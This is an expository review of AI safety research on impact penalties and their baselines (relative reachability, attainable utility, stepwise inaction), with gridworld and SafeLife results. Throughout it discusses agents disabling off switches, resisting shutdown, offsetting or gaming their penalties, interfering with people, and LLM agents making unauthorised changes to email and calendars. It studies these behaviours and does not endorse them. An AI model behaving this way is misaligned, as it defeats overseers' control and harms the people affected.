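Whether a penalty counts gains as well as losses matters little in the vase example, but it matters more when an action mainly gives the agent new options. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in an environment where the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal, unless it first disables an off switch. The baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing throughout. With either relative reachability or attainable utility, agents disabled the switch if only losses counted and left it alone if gains counted too. This is probably because disabling the switch gives the agent many options it would not have if switched off, and takes none away. The result did not hold in a similar environment where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

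A penalty that counts gains can also discourage improvements. A robot that learned to mend vases would be penalized for every vase it mended, since a whole vase makes new things possible.

### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, tried to derive a measure of this kind from a simpler idea, which is that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. If it breaks the vase now, it can't put flowers in it later. Instead of subtracting a penalty, they add a bonus for being able to complete an unknown future task:

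$$\text{bonus}(s) = \beta \, D(s) \sum_i p_i V_i(s)$$

$p_i$ is the probability that the next task will be task $i$. Each task is to reach a particular state, and all tasks are equally likely. $V_i(s)$ is the value of task $i$ when the agent starts it from its current state $s$, and it shrinks with the number of steps needed, just as reachability does. $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task ends in $s$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks.

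With this bonus alone, the agent would have a reason to take food away from someone who was about to eat it, since it might need the food for a future task. Krakovna and colleagues therefore reduce the bonus for any task that would have become harder or impossible if the agent had followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. In a deterministic environment, the value of each task is then the smaller of its value from the agent's state and its value from the baseline state. In the vase example, the average value is 0.925 if the robot breaks nothing, 0.675 if it breaks one vase and 0.225 if it breaks all three. Breaking one vase therefore loses 0.25 and breaking all three loses 0.7, which are the same as the relative reachability scores. In any deterministic environment, the two methods give an agent the same incentives if they use the same baseline.

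The researchers compared this bonus with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. In two of their test environments, boxes blocked the way to coins, which disappeared when the agent collected them. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

| Auxiliary reward | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
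| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | too large to compute |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Collecting a coin already makes the starting state unreachable, so an agent rewarded only for being able to return to that state lost no further reward by pushing the boxes against the walls, and it did so. The future-task agent went around the boxes. The neural network was less reliable than the exact calculation, but it could handle the largest environment.

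### Is impact about the world at all?

Turner (2019), in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, argues that impact shouldn't be measured as a distance between states at all. An event seems like a big deal to us when it changes our ability to get what we want. Losing your keys, failing a critical exam or having your heart broken can do this while leaving nearly every object in the world as it was. Something physical has to change for an event to matter, but many physical changes don't matter. One commenter gives the example of moving a pile of money from the moon to Alpha Centauri, which changes nothing for someone who couldn't reach it on the moon either.

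Another commenter defends comparing world states, arguing that an agent's internal representation of the world would not give weight to every atom of air it displaces, so distance within that representation might track what matters well enough. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares atoms, but the difficulty is then choosing the representation. In the vase example, counting vases and telling them apart gave very different scores for the same damage.

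The objection most relevant to AI is that an agent would need to understand human values in detail to know what people can attain. One reply in the same discussion is that slightly wrong utility functions may be disastrous as goals but much less so as part of a penalty. Turner also answers that the theory describes why people find things impactful, not what designers should build. Another problem is that people can be mistaken about what they can attain. If a driver is unknowingly heading for a cliff, an AI that aimed to keep the driver's estimate of what they can attain high would have a reason to distract them. Turner accepts that the theory is not precise enough to serve as an explicit objective.

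Attainable utility preservation, the penalty that Turner and others built on this idea, avoids both problems by measuring what the agent could attain. It works to the extent that actions that don't change the agent's abilities don't change ours either. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that this method and the future-task approach protect the agent's own options, and such measures can miss power held by other systems the agent sets up.

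### The SafeLife experiments

For some time these measures worked only in tiny worlds. Exact relative reachability requires a comparison between every pair of states, and in 2019 *SafeLife 1.0* judged that both it and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could apply them to large environments that change on their own. Turner and colleagues took this on the next year, in SafeLife itself. Its levels are large grids based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, and they have billions of possible states. The agents received

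$$r(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} |Q_j(s,a) - Q_j(s,\varnothing)|$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the task reward, λ is the scaling factor, $m$ is the number of reward functions in the penalty and ∅ is the no-op. $Q_j(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent can expect to collect under reward function $j$ if it starts in state $s$ and takes action $a$ first.

Earlier experiments in gridworlds had used many auxiliary reward functions, but Turner and colleagues used only one, which they did not design with the task in mind. They collected an agent's views of the game while it moved at random for 100,000 steps, then trained a neural network to compress each view into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to attain this reward, then 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty in force. Some other agents trained without a penalty, and others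 with a penalty for every cell that differed from its initial value. The researchers trained and tested each agent on the same eight random levels, and generally repeated this with four sets of levels and five random seeds for each set.

The task reward ignored green cells, so damage to green patterns served as the measure of side effects. This table compares attainable utility preservation with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

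| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |

Agents penalised for changed cells did better on side effects in two of the three tasks where nothing changed by itself, but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, these agents wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. Turner and colleagues scored side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent, which is itself a distance between world states. This scoring favoured the agents in the static tasks, because an agent penalised for every changed cell there is nearly optimising the score directly.

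Turner and colleagues suspect that a single arbitrary reward function was enough because destroying patterns makes many different goals harder to achieve. Agents with four or eight auxiliary functions did surprisingly poorly, even though adding functions had helped in the gridworlds, and nobody could explain why. The scaling factor also had to be chosen carefully, because the agents stopped moving when it was too high.

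### Work since then

The recent paper *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adapts attainable utility to language models. It replaces the $Q$ functions, which are hard to compute, with scores from any source, including smaller language models.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes low impact the fourth of five ranked objectives, below deferring to humans, keeping the off switch usable and telling the truth, and above the task itself. The agent can't observe the true state, so the penalty compares its beliefs before and after an action:

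$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} |\mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_j] - \mathbb{E}_{b}[u_j]|$$

The agent's beliefs about the state are $b$ before the action and $b'$ after it. Each of the $k$ functions $u_j$ scores a state from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}_{b}[u_j]$ is the score the agent expects under beliefs $b$. For example, one function might score whether the off switch still works. Because these functions score states directly, the penalty reflects what the agent can attain only if designers choose functions that represent it. Krakovna and colleagues use β to let the reward for a valuable omelette outweigh the penalty for some broken eggs, whereas Nayebi sets the weights so that no task reward can outweigh a breach of a higher objective. Nayebi proves theorems about such agents but reports no experiments. He says that extending the impact signal from chats of about 4,000 tokens to agents that use tools for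 hours will require richer data.

For agents that already use tools, researchers have mostly turned to explicit rules and permissions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a guard called POLAR that blocks actions that are hard to reverse, a property closely related to unreachability. *RLVP* (2026) trained language agents with a reward for the outcome and a separate penalty for breaking rules along the way, such as changing something before reading it. Violations fell almost to zero, and the agents still completed most tasks with about as many actions as before. But people had to write those rules, which general impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

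*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised and counted any other change as collateral damage. For example, an agent might cancel a whole series of meetings when the user wanted to cancel only one, or forward one of two emails that fit the description without asking which the user meant. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of those that achieved the user's goal. Rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Instructing three of the models to follow a confirmation policy reduced the damage by 52 to 71%, but also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

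A list of permissions removes the need to measure distance, since each change is either on the list or not. It also brings back magnitude insensitivity, because a run with one stray comment on an internal ticket adds as much to the 15.2% as a run with several unauthorised emails to customers. The researchers do, however, report separately that about half of the damaging runs affected people outside the organisation.

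## Which baseline should an agent's effects be compared with?

Designers of impact penalties have mostly chosen among three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the environment as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the environment would have reached by now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have followed if the agent had taken its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its latest one. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise version.

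Let $s_t^{(k)}$ be the state at time $t$ if the agent acts as it really did until time $k$ and takes the no-op from then on. Suppose the agent has taken actions $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ and is now in state $s_3$.

| Baseline | Actions leading to it | Baseline state |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | none, time stays at 0 | $s_0$ |
| Inaction | no-op, no-op, no-op | $s_3^{(0)}$ |
| Stepwise inaction | $a_0$, $a_1$, no-op | $s_3^{(2)}$ |

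Turner and colleagues point out that designers make an assumption about what is worth preserving whichever baseline they choose. Designers who use the starting state assume that things were already well arranged when the agent arrived. Those who use the inaction baseline assume that the processes then under way would have arranged things well, and those who use the stepwise baseline assume that people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does.

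None of the three baselines is meant as an ideal. Someone may die while the agent does nothing, but the death should not count as the agent's effect because the agent did not cause it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* similarly says that work on side effects uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for judging how well the agent performs.

### Interference and the sushi belt

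Krakovna and colleagues use a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant to illustrate interference. The belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent's task, reaching a goal square, has nothing to do with the sushi.

With the starting-state baseline, the agent receives a penalty once the person has eaten, because the dish was there at the start and nobody can bring it back. The agent can reduce this penalty by stepping onto the dish's square, which knocks the dish off the belt and out of the person's reach. With either of the other baselines, the person also eats the sushi in the comparison state, so the agent gains nothing by taking it away.

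In their later paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues turned this idea into a test. Set the task reward to zero, so that only the penalty or bonus remains. If the agent can now do better than it would by following the baseline policy, it has an incentive to interfere. They apply the test to an environment with two states, where doing nothing leads from $x_0$ to $x_1$ for good, but the agent can also choose to stay in $x_0$. An agent with their future-task bonus and no baseline will hold the environment in $x_0$ whenever

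$$F(0) > (1 - \gamma)\,F(1)$$

where $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ are the probabilities that the next task will be to reach $x_0$ or $x_1$. At a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the agent interferes unless $x_1$ is at least a hundred times as likely to be wanted. In the sushi environment, an agent with this bonus took the dish in every episode. With an inaction baseline it never did. A neural-network version interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

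Krakovna and colleagues prove that their method creates no incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, but chance makes the problem harder. Suppose a person walks into the room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone on that occasion, and should avoid breaking the vase itself on the other nine. An average over all ten occasions would be the wrong baseline in both cases. The baseline has to include the same accidents as the actual run, which in a simulator means using the same random seed. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator. Pearl's procedure also keeps outside factors as they were, though they do not draw this connection.

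### Offsetting and the vase belt

In another of the 2018 paper's environments, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. It should then leave the vase alone, but with the inaction baseline it has a reason to put the vase back.

In a simplified version, an episode lasts 20 steps and the agent earns 50 for removing the vase. In the baseline, where the agent does nothing, the vase breaks at step 3. The agent loses 1 for each step at which the vase is intact but would be broken in the baseline, or the reverse. The agent removes the vase at step 1 and earns the 50. If it then does nothing, the vase differs from the baseline from step 3 to step 20, so the agent loses 18 and ends with 32. If it puts the vase back at step 2 and the vase breaks at step 5, the vase differs only at steps 3 and 4, and the agent ends with 48. Lowering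 the scaling factor β narrows this gap but never reverses it, because the agent already has the reward and its later actions affect only the penalty.

The starting-state baseline does not cause this problem, since the vase was intact at the start. The stepwise baseline does not cause it either, because once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing would leave it there. An agent that then does nothing matches its baseline at every later step. Each action incurs its penalty once, at the same time as its reward.

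### The gridworld experiments

In the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines with the unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility measures. They also varied whether the measures discounted distant states and, for relative reachability and attainable utility, whether gains counted as well as losses. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all after that.

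The researchers measured behaviour with a performance score hidden from the agents, scaled here so that 1 means the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 means the undesired behaviour. For each penalty in each environment, they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average score over the last 100 episodes. This favours the penalties, since the designer of a real system would have no such score to tune against. It also makes the failures more convincing, because a score of 0 means that none of the eight values prevented the undesired behaviour.

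| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the dish, except with unreachability | leaves the vase safe | corner with unreachability only |
| Inaction | leaves the dish | puts the vase back with most measures | corner with unreachability only |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the dish | leaves the vase safe | corner with unreachability only |

In the sushi environment, agents with no penalty scored 0.8, because they sometimes walked into the dish by chance. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline. Unreachability did well with the same baseline, but only because its penalty had no influence. The agent can't restore the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum. Reaching the goal takes equally long with or without touching the dish, so even a tiny penalty can determine whether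 the agent touches it. The experiment therefore shows that an incentive to interfere exists, but not how much task reward an agent would give up to do so.

In the vase test, agents with no penalty scored 0.98. Under the inaction baseline, agents penalized with discounted unreachability or discounted relative reachability scored 0. Agents avoided offsetting when the measure was undiscounted and counted only losses. The agent can always put the vase back on the belt, so taking it off loses nothing by that measure and leaves nothing to offset. Agents penalized with discounted attainable utility that counted only losses sometimes avoided offsetting, which the researchers attributed to convergence problems.

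Nothing moves by itself in the box environment, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same there. Unreachability still failed with the stepwise baseline, because the measure treats all irreversible changes alike and a better baseline doesn't change that. The vase results show that a lenient measure can hide a fault in the baseline.

Turner and colleagues ran a separate comparison in similar gridworlds, using up to 30 randomly generated reward functions to measure attainable utility, and the two sets of results largely agree. Neither set is much evidence about large systems. The agents in the 2018 paper learned a separate value for every combination of state and action, which is possible only when there are few combinations. They also had a perfect simulator that gave the outcome of every no-op. An agent in a real kitchen would have to predict what would have happened if it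 had done nothing, and neither comparison tests how an agent behaves when those predictions are wrong.

Researchers still choose the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it doesn't penalise doing nothing, or penalise one action repeatedly. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related comparison. Its penalty is β times the rate at which an action does harm relative to a reference action. Designers can specify the reference action in advance or take it from a baseline policy. For a patient with an early-stage disease, one might compare surgery with a less invasive treatment.

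### Delayed effects

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline lets an agent avoid a penalty for delayed damage. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact in the air one step later, so there is little to penalise. By the time it hits the ground, the baseline also contains a broken vase, because doing nothing would not have saved it.

The usual fix is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows if the agent does nothing from some state onwards. The agent compares a rollout from its current state with one from the baseline state. The vase falls and breaks in the first rollout but stays where it was in the second, so the agent incurs a penalty as soon as it drops the vase.

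Krakovna and colleagues compare the rollouts at every future step, giving less weight to later ones. For any measure $V$ of what a state is worth, the rollout value of the current state is

$$RV(s_t) = (1 - \gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, V\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

Suppose $V$ is 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it breaks, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the agent puts the vase on a belt where it will break two steps later. The rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. If the agent had done nothing, the value would have been 1, so the penalty is 0.81 before scaling.

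Turner and colleagues instead compare the rollouts at a single later step, which is simpler but misses whatever happens after that step. They also give an example where the delay matters to safety. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the penalty measures its ability to stay on. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, the penalty is only 1, because after a no-op it could still have disabled the switch at the second. If the comparison were with actually being shut down, the penalty would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at their usual discount factor of 0.996. Their agent without rollouts failed this test.

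Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, observe that rollouts can be misleading because they allow the agent only one action. A robot that jumps cannot prepare to land in the rollout, so the rollout predicts a crash that the robot would avoid. They suggest letting the rollout follow some other policy, such as the agent's own.

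### When an agent should undo its own effects

Rollouts don't help prevent a delayed effect that the agent has already been penalized for. In an example from the future-tasks paper, an agent must open the front door to go to the store. The wind will knock over a vase in the house unless the agent closes the door.

Suppose an action receives a penalty of 1 if it changes the vase's final state from intact to broken. The table gives each action's penalty under the stepwise baseline with rollouts and under the inaction baseline without rollouts.

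| Penalty | Opening the door | Then leaving it open | Or closing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, losses only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, gains count too | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Inaction | 0 | 1 for each step the vase is broken | 0 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty for breaking the vase when it opens the door, whether or not the vase ever breaks. From then on, the default outcome is a broken vase, so closing the door takes time without reducing the penalty. If the penalty also counts gains, closing the door increases it. Under the inaction baseline, the vase is still intact in the comparison state, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

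In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), argues that this is a general trade-off. The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting because it does not account for the agent's earlier actions, and for the same reason it gives the agent no incentive to stop a harmful process it has started. She also describes a car that must accelerate to reach its destination and then keeps its speed unless the agent acts. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. The agent receives a penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian adds no further penalty, but braking would probably incur one.

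Armstrong commented that the example shows a need for more knowledge of what things mean, since killing a pedestrian is terrible and making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo any delayed effect, and that the deviation measure should determine how much each effect matters. Her reply separates the two roles of closeness. Weighting the pedestrian's death a thousand times more heavily would still not make the car stop, because the collision is in the baseline too.

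Whether offsetting is desirable depends on whether the effect was the point of the task. The agent should not put the vase back on the belt, because the task was to save it, but it should close the door, which it opened only to get out. Krakovna recommends the inaction baseline, which allows both kinds of offsetting, together with a task reward that protects the intended result. In the simplified vase example, designers could give the agent a reward of 2 for every step at which the vase is intact, instead of 50 for removing it from the belt. Leaving the vase off the belt would then score 40 − 18 = 22, while putting it back would score 8 − 2 = 6.

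If designers cannot change the reward in this way, they could restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. When the agent earns its reward for saving the vase, the new baseline starts with the vase off the belt. Opening the door earns no reward, so in that example the baseline still starts with the door closed. This method works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements.

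Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to relying on the reward to prevent offsetting. A reward large enough to do this may also make the agent ignore other side effects of the rewarded states. Many tasks have no end point. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal graph to find the consequences of reaching the goal, and discouraging the agent from undoing those consequences but not its other effects. They don't know how to extend this to tasks without a goal state, and they regard offsetting as unsolved.

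Naiff and Goel see some merit in a compromise: the agent plans several steps at a time and compares the whole plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would then have a reason to close a door it opened a minute ago, but not to reverse something it did last year. They consider long-term offsetting more dangerous because people may have made decisions that depend on the original change. The compromise still misses effects that appear after the period ends.

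Another option, raised in the comments on Krakovna's post, is to compare the next state with the present one. A collision would then count as a large change even if it were the default outcome. Turner replied that shutdown would also count as a large change, so an agent would have a strong incentive to avoid being switched off if it could.

### Paying to give up an option

Armstrong's post *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020) raises a different problem, time-inconsistency. He calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to restrict what it can choose later. In his example, a robot on a grid earns a reward for reaching a blue button. Its penalty is an attainable utility penalty with a single auxiliary reward, for reaching a red button. The robot's own reward doesn't depend on the red button, but its penalty depends on how soon it could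 get there.

The short route to the blue button takes 8 steps. The robot starts 7 steps from the red button, comes within 3 steps of it, and ends 7 steps away again. If both rewards are 1 and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the robot could attain $\gamma^n$ from a position $n$ steps from the red button. Adding up the changes on the way in and out gives

$$\text{reward} - \text{penalty} = \gamma^8 - 2(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$$

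With $\gamma$ at 0.9, this is about 0.43 − 0.50, so the robot does better by staying put. A 46-step detour keeps the robot at least 7 steps from the red button but takes it as far as 30 steps away, and at this discount factor the detour is even worse.

Armstrong then lets the robot block itself for a while from moving south, a move it would never have made anyway. Blocking itself has no downside apart from the penalty. For simplicity, suppose the robot then cannot reach the red button for 15 turns. The value it could attain falls from $\gamma^7$ to $\gamma^{15}$, which incurs a penalty of about 0.27. But the remaining wait now shrinks by one turn at each step, whether the robot moves or not, so walking to the blue button incurs no further penalty. The robot ends up with about 0.43 − 0.27 = 0.16.

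This calculation uses the stepwise baseline, but Armstrong's argument covers all three baselines, despite the post's title. With the starting-state and inaction baselines, the robot in the comparison stays 7 steps from the red button, and the real robot is penalized at every step where its distance differs. On the short route, these penalties add up to about 0.94. A restriction that kept the red button at least 7 turns away throughout the trip would reduce the penalty to zero.

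Changing the baseline does not help because the problem is in the deviation measure. Attainable utility depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions, so the agent can lower its penalty by changing which actions are available. Both reachability measures also depend on the agent's best policy. A penalty that compared only the positions of objects would give the robot no reason to restrict itself.

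The word "inconsistent" is disputable. If the description of each state includes whether the robot can move south, the penalty is an ordinary function of states, and the robot's earlier and later preferences agree. It prefers states in which it cannot move south. The robot still behaves the same way, so designers who wanted to limit its effects on the world would still get a robot that tampers with the comparison.

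### Moving the point of comparison

The stepwise baseline moves along with the agent, and the world from which we measure closeness can shift in a similar way in a nested counterfactual, such as "if A had been so, then if B had been so, C would have been so". Under Lewis's rule in *Ordering Semantics*, we always measure closeness from the world where we evaluate the sentence, so we go to the closest A-world, and then to the B-world closest to that world. This may not be the world closest to the starting world where A and B are both true.

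Suppose a robot stayed at home yesterday. It usually leaves by the front door and always shuts doors behind it, but the back door has a faulty latch and swings open again. A vase stands in the front hall, where the wind will break it if the front door is open.

| World | What the robot does | Door left open | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_0$ (actual) | stays at home | none | intact |
| $w_1$ | leaves by the front door and shuts it | none | intact |
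| $w_2$ | leaves by the front door and forgets to shut it | front | broken |
| $w_3$ | leaves by the back door and shuts it | back | intact |

Let A be "the robot went out" and B be "a door was left open". The closest A-world to $w_0$ is $w_1$, because the front door is the usual way out. The closest world where A and B are both true is $w_3$, if using an unusual door is a smaller departure than forgetting to shut one. So if the robot had gone out and a door had been left open, the vase would have survived.

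The ranking from $w_1$ is different. World $w_2$ matches $w_1$ until the robot should shut the door, whereas $w_3$ differs from $w_1$ as soon as the robot chooses a way out. The closest B-world to $w_1$ is therefore $w_2$, where the vase breaks, so the nested sentence "If the robot had gone out, then if a door had been left open, the vase would have broken" is true. The two sentences combine the same suppositions but have different outcomes for the vase, because in the nested one we settle which door the robot used before we suppose that a door was left open.

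Some dispute that the point of comparison should move. *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* adapts a theory of Vann McGee's in which each new supposition is added to the earlier ones, so the nested sentence and the combined one have the same truth value.

The stepwise baseline resembles a nested counterfactual in one respect, though nobody in this literature makes the comparison. Once the agent has opened the door on its way to the store, the stepwise baseline takes the open door as given, just as the nested counterfactual takes the robot's exit by the front door as given. The inaction baseline keeps the original starting point, so the open door still counts as the agent's doing.

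The parallel does not go much further. The nested and combined sentences disagree because a door can be left open in two ways, and one has to be ranked closer than the other. A baseline requires no such choice, because in a deterministic simulator "the agent opened the door and then did nothing" leads to a single state, whether we make the two suppositions together or one after the other. The stepwise and inaction baselines differ because in the first we suppose that the agent did nothing at its latest step, and in the second that it did nothing at any step. Once the agent is standing outside, it has actually opened the door, so the stepwise comparison from there is an ordinary counterfactual with no nesting.

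Unlike truth values, penalties also add up. When gains count toward the penalty, the agent that opens the door and closes it again receives a total penalty of 2 under the stepwise baseline, although the house ends up exactly as it would have been without the agent.

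## What goes wrong when an agent is rewarded for keeping the world similar?

Fine objected that if closeness means everyday resemblance, the closest world where Nixon presses the button is one where the signal fails in the wire and life goes on as before. An agent with an impact penalty can deliberately cancel the effects of its own actions in a similar way. With the inaction baseline, an agent that has been rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back, so that it breaks much as it would have if the agent had done nothing. *Low impact*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, describes a worse case. An AI that has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible also tries to leave the global death rate unchanged, so after curing cancer it acts to keep the number of deaths each year constant.

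### Cancelling an effect to stay close

None of these works compares Fine's objection with offsetting, but the cases have the same structure. An event is about to make a large difference, a smaller event cancels most of it, and a measure of overall resemblance rates the resulting world as more similar because of the cancellation. The smaller event is a current failing in a wire in the Nixon case and a robot putting a vase back on the belt in the other.

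The two problems come from different uses of the measure. Fine's ranking selects the wrong world, so we falsely conclude that the signal would have failed, when in fact there would have been a war. The agent's designers correctly judge that, if the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken and people would have gone on dying of cancer. Their mistake is to reward the agent for matching that outcome, which in Yudkowsky's case leads the AI to kill people.

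Lewis answered Fine by saying that stopping the signal takes an extra miracle. That answer doesn't help with the agent, because the agent can offset its effects without breaking any law of nature, for example by putting a vase back on the belt after taking it off.

The nearest substitute for the extra miracle would be a fixed penalty for each action, since each one departs from a baseline in which the agent does nothing. In the simplified vase example, the agent gained 16 by putting the vase back, so a penalty of more than 16 per action would make it better to leave the vase off the belt. But a robot that had to take ten steps to reach the vase would then incur more than 160 in penalties for a reward of 50. The penalty would also be the same for pressing a launch button as for pressing a light switch.

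Kment's revision of Lewis's ranking looks more promising, but it seems to remove wanted offsetting along with the unwanted kind, as the stepwise baseline does. On his criterion, a shared fact makes two worlds closer only if it has the same explanation in both. If a vase breaks in one world because the agent put it back, and in the other because nobody moved it, the explanations differ, so a penalty built on this rule would give no credit for the match. It would also give no credit for a death rate that stays level because the AI kills people. But it would probably give none for closing the front door before the wind knocks over a vase either, since the vase would then survive because of something the agent did.

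Designers can also change which facts the penalty compares. Suppose a country has 100,000 deaths a year, 25,000 of them from cancer. If the penalty is the size of the change in total deaths, it is 25,000 for a cure and zero for a cure followed by 25,000 killings. If the penalty instead adds the size of the change in cancer deaths to the size of the change in other deaths, it is still 25,000 for the cure alone but rises to 50,000 with the killings. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes the deviation measure as a filter that can weaken the incentive to offset, which comes from the baseline. But the designers had to realise in advance that causes of death matter, and the agent can still reduce its penalty by offsetting changes within any total they did not think to divide.

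### Lewis's priorities as a penalty

Since the agent exploits approximate similarity, one could follow Lewis and give weight only to perfect match. The agent would then gain nothing by putting the vase back, because its movements have warmed the air and scuffed the floor, so the world would still differ from the baseline.

Suppose an agent loses β for every time step at which the world differs from the baseline in any detail. Under deterministic laws, two courses of events that have diverged never match exactly again without a miracle, so the agent's first action ends the match permanently, whatever that action is. Suppose also that the agent is a robot that earns 10 for the path through a vase and 9 for the path around it, in an episode of 20 steps. It loses 20β on either path, so no value of β makes it go around the vase. If β is below 0.5, it takes the short path and breaks the vase, and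 if β is above 0.5, it stays where it is.

The agent can still reduce this penalty by starting later, so it has a reason to delay its work. Similarly, Lewis's ranking implies that Hájek's finger-clicker would have waited until the end of the year.

A penalty that reaches its maximum when the agent first moves is an extreme case of magnitude insensitivity, because breaking a vase afterwards cannot increase it. Tests in a gridworld could easily miss this problem, because an agent there can often restore the exact state by stepping back to where it was.

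In the real world, restoring an exact match would take one of Lewis's big miracles, because every trace would have to be erased. An agent can't perform even a small miracle, so exact restoration is impossible. Elga's egg example doesn't change this, because the world he describes needs both a small miracle and a different past. A coarse measure includes only a few traces. To restore an annual count of deaths, for example, the AI has to restore only one number and can leave the graves and police files as they are.

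One can read Armstrong and Levinstein's list of billions of facts as an attempt to recover some of Lewis's asymmetry without miracles. The more varied the facts, the more separate cover-ups an agent would need. But each added detail also brings the measure closer to perfect match, under which every act gets the same score.

### Why chaos makes acts look alike

Arbital describes two ways in which every act could incur the maximum penalty. If the penalty counts the variables that an act affects, even twitching a thumb eventually affects all of them, because the moving atoms exert a minute gravitational pull on everything else. If the penalty instead adds up how far atoms move, the problem is chaos, since any small act may change the weather a year later as much as a deliberate attempt would. Yudkowsky calls the result chaotic permissiveness: if the air molecules are going to move anyway, "you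 might as well have them end up somewhere you want". An AI that deliberately causes a hurricane then receives no larger penalty than one that waves its arm.

According to Lindner and colleagues, every action in a chaotic environment incurs a large penalty, so the agent does nothing unless the scaling factor is small. If designers lower the factor until the agent acts, the penalty no longer prevents harm that it cannot distinguish from chaotic change. They add that the problem is serious when the environment is sensitive to ordinary actions like moving about. Sensitivity to unusual actions, such as firing weapons, matters less because an agent can do most jobs without them.

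Armstrong and Levinstein worry that designers making the same adjustment might lower the scaling factor a million times while the AI does nothing, then skip past the safe range with the next step. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* offers a calibration method with formal guarantees on how often violations occur, but no scaling factor can separate two acts with the same score on the underlying measure.

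The failure may also appear late. During training, an AI might have a simple model of the world in which most of its actions leave most things unchanged, so the penalty would work as intended. According to Arbital, the same penalty would stop influencing the AI's choices once it learned enough physics to see that every action affects everything. By then the AI might be too intelligent for people to switch off.

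### Counting only foreseeable effects

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The effect is large, but Armstrong and Levinstein argue that it should not count as high impact, since many minor events could have swung such a close election. They propose to count only changes that one could predict in advance.

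This amounts to taking the average before the difference instead of after it. Let $F_a$ be 1 if some fact holds after action $a$ and 0 if it does not, and let $F_\varnothing$ be the same for doing nothing. The two possible penalties are

$$\text{actual: } \; \mathbb{E}\,|F_a - F_\varnothing| \qquad\qquad \text{foreseeable: } \; |\mathbb{E}F_a - \mathbb{E}F_\varnothing|$$

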